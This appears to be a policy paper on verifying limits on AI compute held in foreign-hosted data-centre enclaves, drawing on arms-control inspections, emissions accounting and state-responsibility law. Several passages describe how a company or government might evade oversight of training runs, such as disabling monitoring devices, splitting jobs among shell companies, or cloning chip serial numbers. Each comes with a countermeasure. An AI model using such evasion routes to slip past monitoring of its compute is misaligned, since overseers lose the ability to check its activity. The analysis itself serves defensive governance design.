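The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1987, when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each could inspect the other's missile sites, but many American missiles were in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, and some Soviet ones were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Netherlands had a base for American missiles but held none. None of these "basing countries" was a party to the treaty. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that their consent was necessary, particularly for inspections, so the two powers needed further agreements with them.

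Three sets of agreements let Soviet inspectors into American bases in Western host countries. The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union inspection rights against the United States. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991) committed the five host countries to help with inspections. Each host also exchanged notes with the Soviet Union. Britain's notes, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991), gave inspection rights directly to the Soviet government and its inspectors, while British law stayed in force on British territory. Belgium's government asked parliament to approve both its agreement with the United States and its notes with the Soviet Union, according to a document from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives.

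The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) records that East Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed in exchanges of notes with the United States to accept American inspectors. Every government that could have stopped an inspector had therefore consented before the first inspection.

The five-country agreement also removed most of the hosts' opportunities to delay. Hosts had 15 days to object to a name on the Soviet list, and could do so only if the person had committed a crime or been expelled. Within 25 days, they had to issue visas valid for at least two years. When a Soviet aircraft filed its flight plan, the host had 90 minutes to approve or amend the route. Once the Soviet team named a base, the host had to help it arrive within nine hours.

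The hosts kept the powers they cared about most, which were to choose the roads, join the Americans in examining the inspectors' equipment, and have an inspector who broke the rules disqualified. The United States remained "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for its own bases. It also promised to get the hosts' agreement before changing the relevant inspection rules in any way that affected their interests.

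Soviet teams gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival but, as Richter describes, did not have to name the base until they had been in the country for at least four hours. Once they named it, the Americans had an hour to stop any missiles from leaving. Naming the base late kept the target secret for as long as possible. The delay would work less well in a country with only one enclave, because the company would know the destination as soon as the inspectors applied to land.

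The arrangement worked in practice. In July 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that 20 Soviet inspectors had landed at the Greenham Common air base in England to count American cruise missiles. A British minister had told the UK Parliament (1988) that British officials would escort them throughout their stay. According to Richter, the two powers had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the summer of 1991, and the basing countries had to set up new units in their armed forces and ministries to handle the work.

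For the enclave, the equivalent would be an AI agreement that binds G, a hosting agreement in which H promises to help, and a direct undertaking from H to the treaty body to give inspectors access. The direct undertaking is easy to overlook, but it is valuable because it would still bind H if the two governments removed the inspection clause from their hosting agreement. The parties to the Luxembourg agreement can amend it whenever they both wish, and under similar terms H and G could quietly delete a clause that existed only between them.

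The INF definition of a basing country covers any third country where the missiles, their launchers or their support structures were located at any time after 1 November 1987, according to the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A former base therefore remained open to inspection after the missiles were moved out. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to former enclaves, so that H and G could not avoid a visit by ending their hosting agreement or moving the chips to an adjacent hall.

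The comparison has two weaknesses. American forces controlled the missiles at these bases, so Washington could order its own people to open the buildings. At the enclave, the people with the passwords work for a company from O, and a fourth document would have to bind them. The hosts were also American allies that wanted the treaty to succeed. Their conduct shows that advance consent can remove delays and confusion, but it is weak evidence of how a host or guest with something to hide would behave.

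### Consent in advance and a clause overriding inviolability

The Luxembourg agreement presumes Estonia's approval to enter in an emergency such as a fire, so no one has to contact an Estonian official first. The same mechanism would work for advance consent to inspections. H and G could add a second presumption to their agreement, that G approves entry by any inspector on the treaty body's list once the body has ordered an inspection. Their agreement could also require G to make the operator preserve its logs, staff the site around the clock and provide an engineer with full administrator rights within an hour.

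A presumption would let H's police escort the inspectors into the data centre without breaching the hosting agreement, even if G now objected. The inspectors would still need to get past locks and encryption, so the company's contract and G's law should both require it to cooperate.

The most recent model for hosting agreements gives treaty inspectors no right to enter. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) sets out this framework for digital embassies, including those with large-scale compute. It recommends defining and logging every request for access by the host "or third parties", and suggests that a joint commission regularly review the monitoring data and audit results. It also recommends independent audits and, where appropriate, AI safety evaluations, but the organisations involved would commission these themselves.

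Parts of the framework could still help inspectors. A log that a joint commission had already reviewed would be harder to falsify when they arrived. The World Economic Forum also recommends letting guests use end-to-end encryption with no keys held by intermediaries, which could make inspectors' work harder. This encryption is sensible protection against a prying host, but neither H nor the company could decrypt a customer's files for an inspector.

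Advance consent works best for new enclaves, because G would have to agree to reopen the hosting agreement for an existing one. An AI agreement could cover all of them at once by providing that no inviolability or immunity that one party has granted another prevents an authorised inspection. If H and G both joined, G would have little basis to object when H followed the newer rule, and H would not have to renegotiate with each guest.

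Governments would probably resist such a clause if it seemed to open their embassies. Negotiators could exempt embassies by limiting the clause to enclaves above a certain size, and this would weaken the agreement only slightly. An embassy basement could hold 17 H100s, just over the threshold for a covered cluster in MIRI's draft, and they would draw only about 12 kilowatts. But at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would need almost five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster big enough to do it in a week would draw well over 2 megawatts including cooling, and the host's electricity company would notice that load.

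The clause should also cover shipments. Denza explains that under older diplomatic practice, a host that suspected a diplomatic bag could challenge it, and the sending state then had to take it back unopened or allow an inspection. The Vienna Convention abolished this procedure for diplomatic bags, but H and G could revive it for crates of chips. G could keep a crate's contents secret by taking it back, and either way no uncounted hardware would enter the hall.

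### Managed access

Inspectors who have a right of entry may still not be allowed to see everything. Under managed access, the inspected state may shield secrets that are irrelevant to the inspectors' question, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the question in another way. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for chemical weapons and reserves challenge inspections for specially designated inspectors. Permitted precautions include covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all.

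Logging off computers makes sense in a chemical plant, where they are incidental to the inspection, but in a data centre it could hide the breach. An AI agreement would need its own list of precautions, perhaps allowing G to hide the contents of a model or a database but not the size of a job, the chips it used or how long it ran. Under a simpler version of this rule, missile inspectors could look inside a space only if it was large enough to hold a banned item, and they had no right to open the missiles. Physical size would not work as a guide in a server hall, because a forbidden training run and a weather forecast can use identical machines.

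Random selection is more promising. Belfield suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, where they would check whether remote monitoring devices had been tampered with. Suppose each of the enclave's 12,500 servers has such a device and the company has disabled 1,000 of the devices. Inspectors who chose 50 servers at random would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one disabled device. If the company had disabled only 125, the same sample would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. Those 125 servers hold 1,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month.

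Inspectors would need to check about 300 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the smaller fraud. Five pairs of inspectors could do that in ten hours, at ten minutes per server. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves after they arrive, because a company that knew the list in advance could repair those servers first.

This method assumes that trustworthy monitoring devices exist and were in place before the dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as possible now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier judgment that the highest level of assurance, which combines short-notice visits with hardware checks and monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore count the enclave's chips today with some confidence, but would find it much harder to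 reconstruct what those chips did last month if the company were determined to deceive them.

### Measurements without entry

Some evidence does not depend on G's permission. Once G lets inspectors install instruments, they can collect more without returning.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Nobody's on the ground | A large building and its waste heat | Whose law applies, or what the chips compute |
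| Power and heat readings outside | H | Whether the declared chips could explain the energy use | The type of chip, or the purpose of a job |
| Monitoring at the gate | H, and G if inspectors open crates | Chips entering or leaving | Models leaving over the network |
| Volume of network traffic | H or the cable operator; G may object | Heavy exchange with another data centre | The content, if it is encrypted |
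| Cameras in the hall | G and the company | Whether someone adds, removes or alters chips | What unaltered chips compute |
| Job logs and devices on the machines | G and the company | How many chips ran a job, and for how long | Anything reliable, if the company has tampered with them |

Scher and Thiergart consider gate monitoring feasible within two years and suggest that ordinary fences and cameras may be enough if both sides can watch them. The INF Treaty is a precedent, though not one in a third country. American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At the enclave, authority is easiest to divide at the gate, because inspectors could stand on H's side without entering G's premises.

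Power readings are less precise when a hall mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary processors, a difficulty that Scher and Thiergart list. G could make the readings more useful by letting inspectors record the mix when the enclave opens.

Inspectors could also use that opening visit to check the data centre's design for hidden rooms, which Baker and colleagues recommend and the IAEA does at nuclear plants. The best time would be during construction, before H had given up its right to enter. H could then take inspectors through every room, and they could install tamper-evident cameras before G's equipment arrived.

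Measuring network traffic raises a legal difficulty because the Luxembourg agreement protects the confidentiality of the centre's communications and forbids restrictions on them. H could measure how much data passes through a cable without reading it, but G could argue that even the volume reveals something about its work. A hosting agreement should state which measurements H may take and share.

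Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites to rely more on technical monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They also point out that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. An agreement could apply the same principle to the enclave by allowing the machines to run only while the agreed cameras and meters were working. G could not then switch off the instruments without stopping its data centre.

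## Compute counted twice and compute not counted

Inspectors with access to the enclave can count its chips, but the treaty body still has to decide which state's total should include them. Suppose an agreement caps H, G and O at 500,000 H100-equivalents each. Outside the enclave, H has 450,000, G has 420,000 and O has 350,000, all on their own territory. The enclave adds 100,000, so the three states' true combined total is 1,320,000.

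| Who reports the enclave | H's total | G's total | O's total | Sum | Over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H only (host rule) | 550,000 | 420,000 | 350,000 | 1,320,000 | H, by 50,000 |
| G only (guest rule) | 450,000 | 520,000 | 350,000 | 1,320,000 | G, by 20,000 |
| O only (operator rule) | 450,000 | 420,000 | 450,000 | 1,320,000 | Nobody |
| All three | 550,000 | 520,000 | 450,000 | 1,520,000 | H and G |
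| None of them | 450,000 | 420,000 | 350,000 | 1,220,000 | Nobody |

The outcome in the last row can occur even if every state reports honestly. H could apply the guest rule, G the operator rule and O the host rule, and each would submit a register it considered complete.

Any rule that attributes the compute to a single state gives the correct total, but the choice of rule determines which government, if any, is in breach. H and G would both argue for the operator rule, since only O has room for the whole enclave. O might accept this while it has 150,000 to spare, then change its mind when its own companies want to build.

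All three governments do best if nobody reports the enclave, because each then keeps all the unused room under its cap. Complaints would have to come from other parties, which may not know it exists. If H, G and O later filled their caps, they would together have 1,600,000 H100-equivalents under caps totalling 1,500,000. Each additional unreported enclave would increase the excess.

### When each error matters

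Double reporting does the most damage under a cap on capacity. If all three states report the enclave, H has to give up 50,000 H100-equivalents and G has to give up 20,000, while any single rule would require the three to give up at most 50,000 in total. But H and G would notice the error at once and have a strong reason to get it corrected.

Under a duty to declare sites, a second report is useful because the treaty body can compare the two, as in the two-report model based on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under a limit on training runs, a second report does little harm, provided the treaty body recognises that both reports describe the same run. Each run would need its own reference number for this. If the treaty body instead added together two reports of one run of 6 × 10²³ operations, a legal run would appear to exceed a limit of 10²⁴.

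A gap weakens every kind of rule. Under the capacity cap, about 8 per cent of the three states' compute would be missing from the total. Under a duty to declare, inspectors would have no entry to check. The effect on a training limit is the most serious, because the enclave performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 40 per cent utilisation and would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about seven hours. If the enclave were left out of one of that draft's 90-day register updates, it could complete about 300 runs of that size before the next update.

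Negotiators should therefore accept too many reports rather than too few, and find a reliable way to remove the duplicates. Governments have tried several ways to do this for other things that cross borders.

### Tanks on another state's soil

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in November 1990, had to account for armies stationed in other countries. It initially counted weapons by alliance. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, each side could have up to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and there were also limits on armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The treaty divided this area into concentric zones, with lower limits on ground weapons towards the centre of Europe.

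An American tank in Germany counted once toward NATO's limit of 20,000 tanks, whether it was attributed to the United States or Germany. If H, G and O formed a bloc with a joint cap of 1,500,000 H100-equivalents, they could likewise report the enclave once, and their total of 1,320,000 would be within the cap. They would still have to divide the allowance among themselves, as NATO's members did. A bloc cap would fail if O belonged to a rival bloc, or if the bloc broke up, as the Warsaw Pact did before the 1990 treaty entered into force.

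At a summit hosted by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the parties signed the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) to replace the bloc limits. The agreement gave each state a national ceiling on the weapons it held anywhere in the treaty area. States with territory in the area also had a territorial ceiling on the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on their soil, including those of foreign forces.

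| State | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling | Room for foreign tanks with its own ceiling full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | None | Not applicable |

An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national total and the German territorial total. This double counting was deliberate, and both totals would have been correct because they measured different things. Luxembourg could have hosted 143 foreign tanks while being allowed none of its own. Poland could have hosted foreign tanks only if it kept fewer of its own than its national ceiling allowed.

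For compute, the agreement could cap both the chips a state holds and the chips on its soil. If G counted as the enclave's holder, it would hold 520,000 chips, over its holdings cap of 500,000. H would have 550,000 chips on its soil, which would exceed a territorial cap of 500,000 but not one of 600,000. Negotiators could choose the higher cap to let H host enclaves without letting it hold more chips of its own.

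Two ledgers also help expose errors. If all the chips are on the parties' territory and held by the parties, both ledgers must have the same total. Suppose H lists the enclave on its territory, but G and O both leave it out of their holdings. The territorial ledger would total 1,320,000 and the holdings ledger 1,220,000, so the treaty body would know that someone had failed to claim 100,000. If G and O both claimed the enclave, the holdings ledger would total 1,420,000, and the difference would reveal the duplicate. The check fails only if H, G and O all leave the enclave out, because both ledgers would then total 1,220,000.

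Even with the ledgers, negotiators would have to decide who holds the chips. The 1999 text required a state party to account for and control every weapon in the treaty area, and to count it against a national ceiling. That rule was simple enough to apply to tanks in regular armies. In the example enclave, however, a private company owns and runs the chips, so negotiators would have to choose between G and O.

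Under the 1999 text, a state could have raised its ceiling if another lowered its own by at least as much, with 90 days' notice to everyone. Russia used this flexibility during the negotiations, when it gave up the entitlement to 385 weapons so that Kazakhstan could have some, as the Arms Control Association reported. G could remove its excess in the same way if O gave G 20,000 of its unused allowance. The 1999 text also limited how fast a ceiling could rise without everyone's consent. For tanks, the limit was 150 in five years. A similar limit for chips would stop a state from quickly buying a very large stock.

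The exceptions would need more change. Weapons in transit were exempt from territorial ceilings for up to 21 days in one country and 42 days in total. A host could also exceed its ceiling by up to 153 tanks for an exercise or a temporary deployment, and many states could exceed theirs by up to 459 in exceptional circumstances. The Arms Control Association notes that the text did not define "temporary". In 21 days, the enclave could complete about 70 runs of 10²⁴ operations each, so a transit exemption for chips should cover only those still in their crates.

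### Why the 1999 ceilings never applied

All 30 parties had to ratify the adaptation. Graef explains in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it between 2000 and 2004, though Ukraine never deposited its ratification. NATO's members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. The 1990 treaty therefore remained in force with its outdated blocs and zones.

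Russia suspended its part in that treaty in December 2007 and stopped providing detailed data and accepting inspections. In 2011 NATO's members stopped carrying out their treaty obligations towards Russia. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members intended to suspend the treaty for as long as necessary.

The two-ceiling system therefore has no track record. It failed because of a dispute over Russian troops in countries that didn't want them, which doesn't show that the arithmetic was faulty. But that dispute was about the consent of host states, which the new system was meant to protect. H, G and O could agree on every number and their agreement could still fail because of a dispute about something else.

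According to the Arms Control Association, states removed more than 52,000 weapons under the 1990 treaty and carried out some 6,000 inspections by the end of 2008. The treaty also produced a gap much like the one in the example. When the Soviet Union broke up, the departing Russian army left old equipment in Armenia. Russia reported that it had transferred the weapons, but Armenia said some lacked essential parts and reported different numbers. The treaty's consultative group discussed the discrepancy but could not resolve it, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) still listed Armenia's apparent failure to report equipment from Russia as an open issue.

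Because both states had to report, the others could see that something was missing, but they had no rule for who was responsible in the meantime. An AI agreement could require a state that hands over chips to keep counting them in its own total, whether or not they work, until another state accepts them.

Weapons held by separatists were harder to trace. The Jamestown Foundation's *Gudauta Base and Unaccounted-For Treaty-Limited Equipment* connects unaccounted-for weapons with the conflicts in Transnistria, Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Karabakh. Under the 1999 OSCE text, any party could have raised such a case, and losing authority over weapons would not in itself have ended a state's obligations. H would need a comparable rule if it lost access to the enclave, so that some state's total still included the chips during any dispute between governments.

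### Fuel for international transport

An airliner may take on fuel in one country, belong to a company from a second and land in a third, and governments have never settled which country the flight's emissions belong to under the UN climate agreements. According to *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*, a page from the UN climate change secretariat (UNFCCC), countries calculate these emissions as part of their national inventories but report them separately and leave them out of their national totals.

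If H, G and O treated the enclave this way, their totals would be 450,000, 420,000 and 350,000, with 100,000 on a separate line. The treaty body would know the true sum, and the enclave would be counted only once. None of the three would exceed a cap, because no cap would apply to the separate line. The UNFCCC page describes the same result for fuel. Because the emissions are not in the national totals, they are not subject to the limits that developed countries accepted under the climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

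That would give every government that has reached its cap a reason to put its next data centre in an enclave. H could host one for G and G one for H, and both could keep building indefinitely. Two friendly governments could turn an ordinary data centre into an enclave by signing an agreement, whereas airlines cannot avoid a national climate target by calling a domestic flight international.

Giving the separate line its own cap would prevent this. If the parties limited all enclaves worldwide to 500,000 H100-equivalents, the compute in the example would use a fifth of the cap. The parties would then need a body to allocate capacity under the cap. Aviation has such a body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose *Resolution A42-22* refers to the monitoring, reporting and verification procedures of its carbon-offsetting scheme.

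A separate line that negotiators adopt for convenience may also become permanent. In 1995, countries asked the aviation and shipping organisations for help allocating these emissions, and both organisations were still making submissions to the climate talks in June 2026. Transport & Environment (2021), a campaign group, calls the rule that keeps the emissions out of national totals a misstep and argues that it contradicts the 2015 Paris Agreement. For enclaves, a separate line would be acceptable for a few months, but not as the final rule in an agreement that caps capacity.

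### Adjusting two accounts at once

The Paris Agreement also lets countries trade emission reductions, so the seller and the buyer could both claim the same reduction. The UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2021) addresses this with "corresponding adjustments", in which the seller adds the traded amount to its reported emissions and the buyer subtracts it. If one country emits 90 million tonnes and sells 10 million tonnes of reductions to another that emits 110 million, each reports 100 million and their combined total stays at 200 million.

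The same method could be used with the caps on chips. Suppose the agreement makes H count the enclave, which brings its count to 550,000. H buys 50,000 of unused room from O, subtracts 50,000 from its own count, and O adds 50,000. H then reports 500,000, G 420,000 and O 400,000. No state is over its cap, and the sum is still 1,320,000. Under a guest rule, G would buy 20,000 instead of H buying 50,000.

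Trading makes the choice of attribution rule less important, because a state that might otherwise breach its cap can buy more allowance. H would resist a host rule less if it could buy allowance and pass on the cost to G in the rent. But this works only while some state has allowance to sell. Trading also suits a cap meant to limit the world's total compute much better than one meant to stop any single state from getting ahead, since the strongest state could buy everyone else's allowance.

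The total can be wrong if only one of the two states makes its entry. If H subtracted 50,000 and O added nothing, the total would be 1,270,000, and half the enclave would be missing from it. The Paris guidance calls for reviews that check whether all the countries in a trade have reported it consistently, and for recommended action when they have not.

A deal could also change partway through. Governments added rules for this to international carbon trading in 2024. The Carbon Market Institute's *Article 6.2 Factsheet* (2024) says that a country authorising a trade must specify, among other things, the circumstances in which the authorisation may change and how the change will avoid double counting. H and O should likewise agree in advance what happens if O wants its 50,000 back. Otherwise O might reclaim the room in June while H went on subtracting it until December.

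### One registrar for a jointly launched object

Satellites raise an attribution problem involving states in nearly the same roles. The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which opened for signature in 1975, defines a launching state as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If G ordered a satellite and O launched it from H, all three would be launching states.

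Article II requires the launching states to choose which of them will register the object. The registering state then sends the UN an entry with a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the orbit and the object's general function. The object appears only once, in an entry that names all the launching states.

H, G and O could choose O as the enclave's registrar, and O would count the chips toward its total. The totals would then be 450,000 for H, 420,000 for G and 450,000 for O, all within the limit. The entry would still identify H as host and G as guest, so the treaty body would know whom to approach about the building and the law that applies there.

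G might worry that this choice would extend O's law into the hall. The International Institute of Space Law (IISL) explains that registering a ship, aircraft or space object extends the home state's jurisdiction to it when it leaves that state's territory. The Registration Convention lets launching states agree separately on jurisdiction and control. An AI agreement could provide that registering an enclave does not change whose law governs it.

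The three governments would probably choose whichever state had the most room, even if it had little connection with the data centre. Shipowners have long used a similar freedom to register vessels in countries with light rules. Negotiators could limit the choice to states that pass a test of practical control, such as holding the highest-level administrator accounts. In the example, O would qualify through its company, but G would not unless it had its own staff operating the data centre.

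A more basic weakness is that the Convention has no fallback if launching states cannot agree. If the three states deadlocked over an enclave, its 100,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted. The agreement should make H the registrar until the three choose another state. H would then be 50,000 over its cap until the dispute ended, so it would have a strong motive to settle before the chips arrived. After that, G and O could hold out for payment.

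### The remedies compared

In the table below, G is the holder under the two ceilings, H buys room from O under the paired adjustments, and O is the registrar. All figures are in H100-equivalents, and H's territorial cap is 500,000.

| Remedy | H | G | O | Over a cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ceilings: holdings | 450,000 | 520,000 | 350,000 | G | Still needs a rule for who holds a company's chips |
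| Two ceilings: territory | 550,000 | 420,000 | 350,000 | H | Depends on H's report |
| Separate line, with 100,000 on it | 450,000 | 420,000 | 350,000 | Nobody | No cap on enclaves |
| Paired adjustments | 500,000 | 420,000 | 400,000 | Nobody | One state may fail to make its entry |
| Single registrar | 450,000 | 420,000 | 450,000 | Nobody | States may pick a convenient registrar or none |

The two ceilings are best for exposing a gap, because H has to report the enclave whoever holds it. Paired adjustments are better for handling an excess once everyone has accepted the count. In a combined system, H could report everything on its soil, a single registrar could count the enclave under the holdings cap, and any state over its cap could buy room. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided double counting more simply, by counting each chip against either a country or a company, but under that rule a single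 government could decide which.

### Several guests in one enclave

Suppose G shares the enclave with two other guest states, J and K, and the three hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of it respectively. If each has its own marked racks, each can declare the chips in them. H would report all 100,000 chips, and the treaty body would check that the three declarations added up to that total.

The guests might prefer to pool the chips, so that each could use the whole data centre for its share of the time. Their reports would total 300,000 if all three declared every machine they could use, and zero if each declared only the machines reserved for it alone. The guests should therefore register fixed shares that add up to 100 per cent, and name one state to file a single declaration for the site. With a 40 per cent share, G would have 460,000 H100-equivalents and be within its cap.

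Giving the guests a joint duty without individual shares would be risky. In 1992 the eight Soviet successor states in the conventional forces treaty agreed that their combined weapons cuts would be at least as large as the Soviet Union's would have been. The U.S. Department of State reported that they still had not met this obligation in 2010. Several had specific reasons, including a war, but no single state was responsible for the whole shortfall. The agreement could make H responsible for any part of a shared enclave that no guest had claimed.

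Fixed shares are much less useful for a limit on training runs. In a quarter of the week, or 42 hours, K could complete six runs of 10²⁴ operations on the pooled chips, although its share counts as only 25,000 H100-equivalents under a capacity cap. The limit therefore has to apply to the chips each guest can use at once.

### Capacity that changes user every day

Cloud customers can change much faster than guest states. Suppose a firm from state A rents the whole enclave on Monday and a firm from state B rents it on Tuesday. If chips counted toward the user's state, the two governments would declare a total of 200,000 H100-equivalents if each reported on the day its own firm was renting, and none if each reported on the other's day. If the customer kept changing daily, a register that governments update every 90 days could miss 88 other customers.

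One answer is to use averages. Under the Paris guidance, a country whose climate target covers a single year can report its average annual trade over the whole period, so that a large trade in the target year doesn't distort the result. If A's firm rented all 100,000 H100-equivalents for 73 days of the year, A's average for the year would be 20,000. This would be fairer than a count on one day, but the treaty body would need complete rental records from every cloud company. The average would also not show that the firm could have completed about 250 runs of 10²⁴ operations in those 73 days.

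It would be simpler to assign the chips to a state that doesn't change with the customer, such as the host or the operator's home state, and keep a separate record of use. That record should be in chip-hours, because a training limit applies to the amount of computation rather than the number of chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The firm that rents the enclave for one day gets 2.4 million H100-hours, more than three times as much. The company could flag any customer that uses more than 700,000 H100-hours.

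Scher and Thiergart describe a register of this kind, in which data-centre operators record each job's size, model and project, and whether it is training or inference. Ideally the register would account for all use of the chips. They warn that an operator could probably falsify the record, since nobody reruns the jobs to check it, and that someone could split one job to look like several. For example, ten shell companies could each rent the enclave for 42 minutes, and none would use more than about 70,000 H100-hours. The record would therefore help inspectors choose which customers to examine, but would not prove that no large run had taken place.

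### A register of serial numbers

All these remedies are easier to apply if the treaty body knows how many chips exist before governments argue about whose they are. A register of serial numbers could provide that count. Each chip would have one entry with its serial number, model and location, and separate fields for the host state, the guest state, the operator and the state whose cap it counts toward. The treaty body could then add up the capacity of all the chips in the register without using the fields for states.

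Suppose H, G and O in the example all report the enclave. If every chip is an H100, the reports contain 1,520,000 entries, but 200,000 of them repeat serial numbers another state has already reported. The treaty body removes these duplicates and gets the correct total of 1,320,000. The three governments can keep disputing the last field without changing that total.

Duplicate entries are easy to find because the states have submitted them. To find a gap, the treaty body needs information from someone other than H, G and O. Belfield proposes unique identifiers for the most advanced chips and a registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. If manufacturers had recorded the sale of 1,320,000 chips to buyers in the three states and governments had declared only 1,220,000, the treaty body would have a list of 100,000 missing serial numbers and could ask the last recorded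 buyer of each chip where the chip was.

Manufacturers' reports could be wrong too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests regular and surprise audits in which inspectors compare a registry of chip production and sales with factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchasing records of large cloud companies. For the enclave, inspectors would have records from the factory, H's customs service and O's company, so the chips would go undetected only if all three omitted them.

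The draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies goes further. Its agency would track new chips from production until they are installed in a declared cluster, and parties would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and let the agency observe it. If H and G moved the enclave's chips to the hall next door, the move would change the chips' location in the register without changing the count.

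The same draft treats broken chips as functional until the agency certifies their destruction. Without this rule, a state could easily explain a gap in its count by claiming that chips had broken. If 5 per cent of the three states' chips failed each year, they could write off 66,000 H100-equivalents annually, and in two years a dishonest government could hide an enclave's worth of working chips among the losses. Under the same rule, the weapons in Armenia would have stayed in the count until somebody destroyed them under supervision.

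A register would be weakest for chips sold before it began, since manufacturers may have incomplete records of where those went. The draft asks for serial numbers only "where available". A company could also copy the number of a declared chip onto an undeclared one, and inspectors could detect the duplicate only if they saw both chips. Random checks would help, and so would an identifier inside the chip that its owner could not easily change.

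Counting serial numbers also causes errors because it ignores differences in chip capacity. If the company replaced all the enclave's H100s with chips twice as powerful, the register would still have 100,000 entries for the hall, but the hall's capacity would have doubled. Under the operator rule, O would then have the equivalent of 550,000 H100s and exceed its cap for the first time.

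## Which state answers for a breach

A register of serial numbers can show how many chips are in the enclave and whose cap they count toward, but not who is responsible if someone misuses them. Suppose H, G and O are all parties to an agreement that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors find that one was completed in the enclave. The treaty body has to decide whether the run was the act of one of these states, and whether any of them broke a duty to prevent it.

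A state can be responsible for failing to prevent an act that was not its own. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled on whether Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosnian Muslims in 1995. The Court held that the killings were not Serbia's own acts, because there was no proof that Serbia had instructed the killers or controlled the killings. But it held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the killers and did nothing to stop them. G could be in a similar legal position if a private company trained a forbidden model under G's law.

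### When a training run is a state's own act

The International Law Commission (2001), a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them, but international courts treat many of them as existing law. Lawyers also use the word "attribution" for assigning conduct to a state, which is separate from assigning chips to one. Counting the enclave toward its cap does not make O responsible for everything the company does there.

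| Article | Conduct that counts as a state's act | Example in the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Official acts of the state's own organs, at any level | G's research agency trains a model |
| 5 | Acts of other bodies that exercise governmental authority under the state's law | The company polices the hall under powers that G's law gives it |
| 6 | Acts of another state's organ placed at the state's disposal, when it exercises the state's authority | H lends G police officers, who enforce G's law under G's orders |
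| 8 | Acts of people whom the state instructs, directs or controls | G orders the company to train a model |
| 11 | Acts that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | G endorses the company's banned run and takes over the project |

Article 4 leaves a government few ways to avoid responsibility. Under Article 7, G would be responsible for its research agency even if the agency had ignored a minister's order not to train the model. Under Article 3, G could not excuse the training run on the ground that its own law allowed it.

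Article 5 rarely applies to ordinary business. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. Training a commercial model is closer to selling tickets. State ownership is not decisive, so a large stake held by G's sovereign wealth fund would not by itself make the company's training run an act of G.

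Article 6 covers only state organs, so O cannot "lend" a private company to G. The commentary also discusses a case close to the enclave, in which Swiss police applied Swiss immigration rules in Liechtenstein with Liechtenstein's consent. The European Commission of Human Rights treated them as exercising Switzerland's authority. If G's officials in H approved a banned run, the approval would likewise be G's act.

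### The "effective control" test

Most disputes about a company's run would be about how much control Article 8 requires a state to have. In the leading case, Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom the United States financed, trained and equipped. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for everything they did. As the International Law Commission explains, general dependence and support were not enough. To be responsible for the contras' violations, the United States had to have "effective control" of the particular operations in which they occurred.

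The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control". To meet this test, a state must help plan and supervise an armed group's military operations, as well as finance and equip the group. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with individuals' criminal responsibility. In the 2007 Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test for states.

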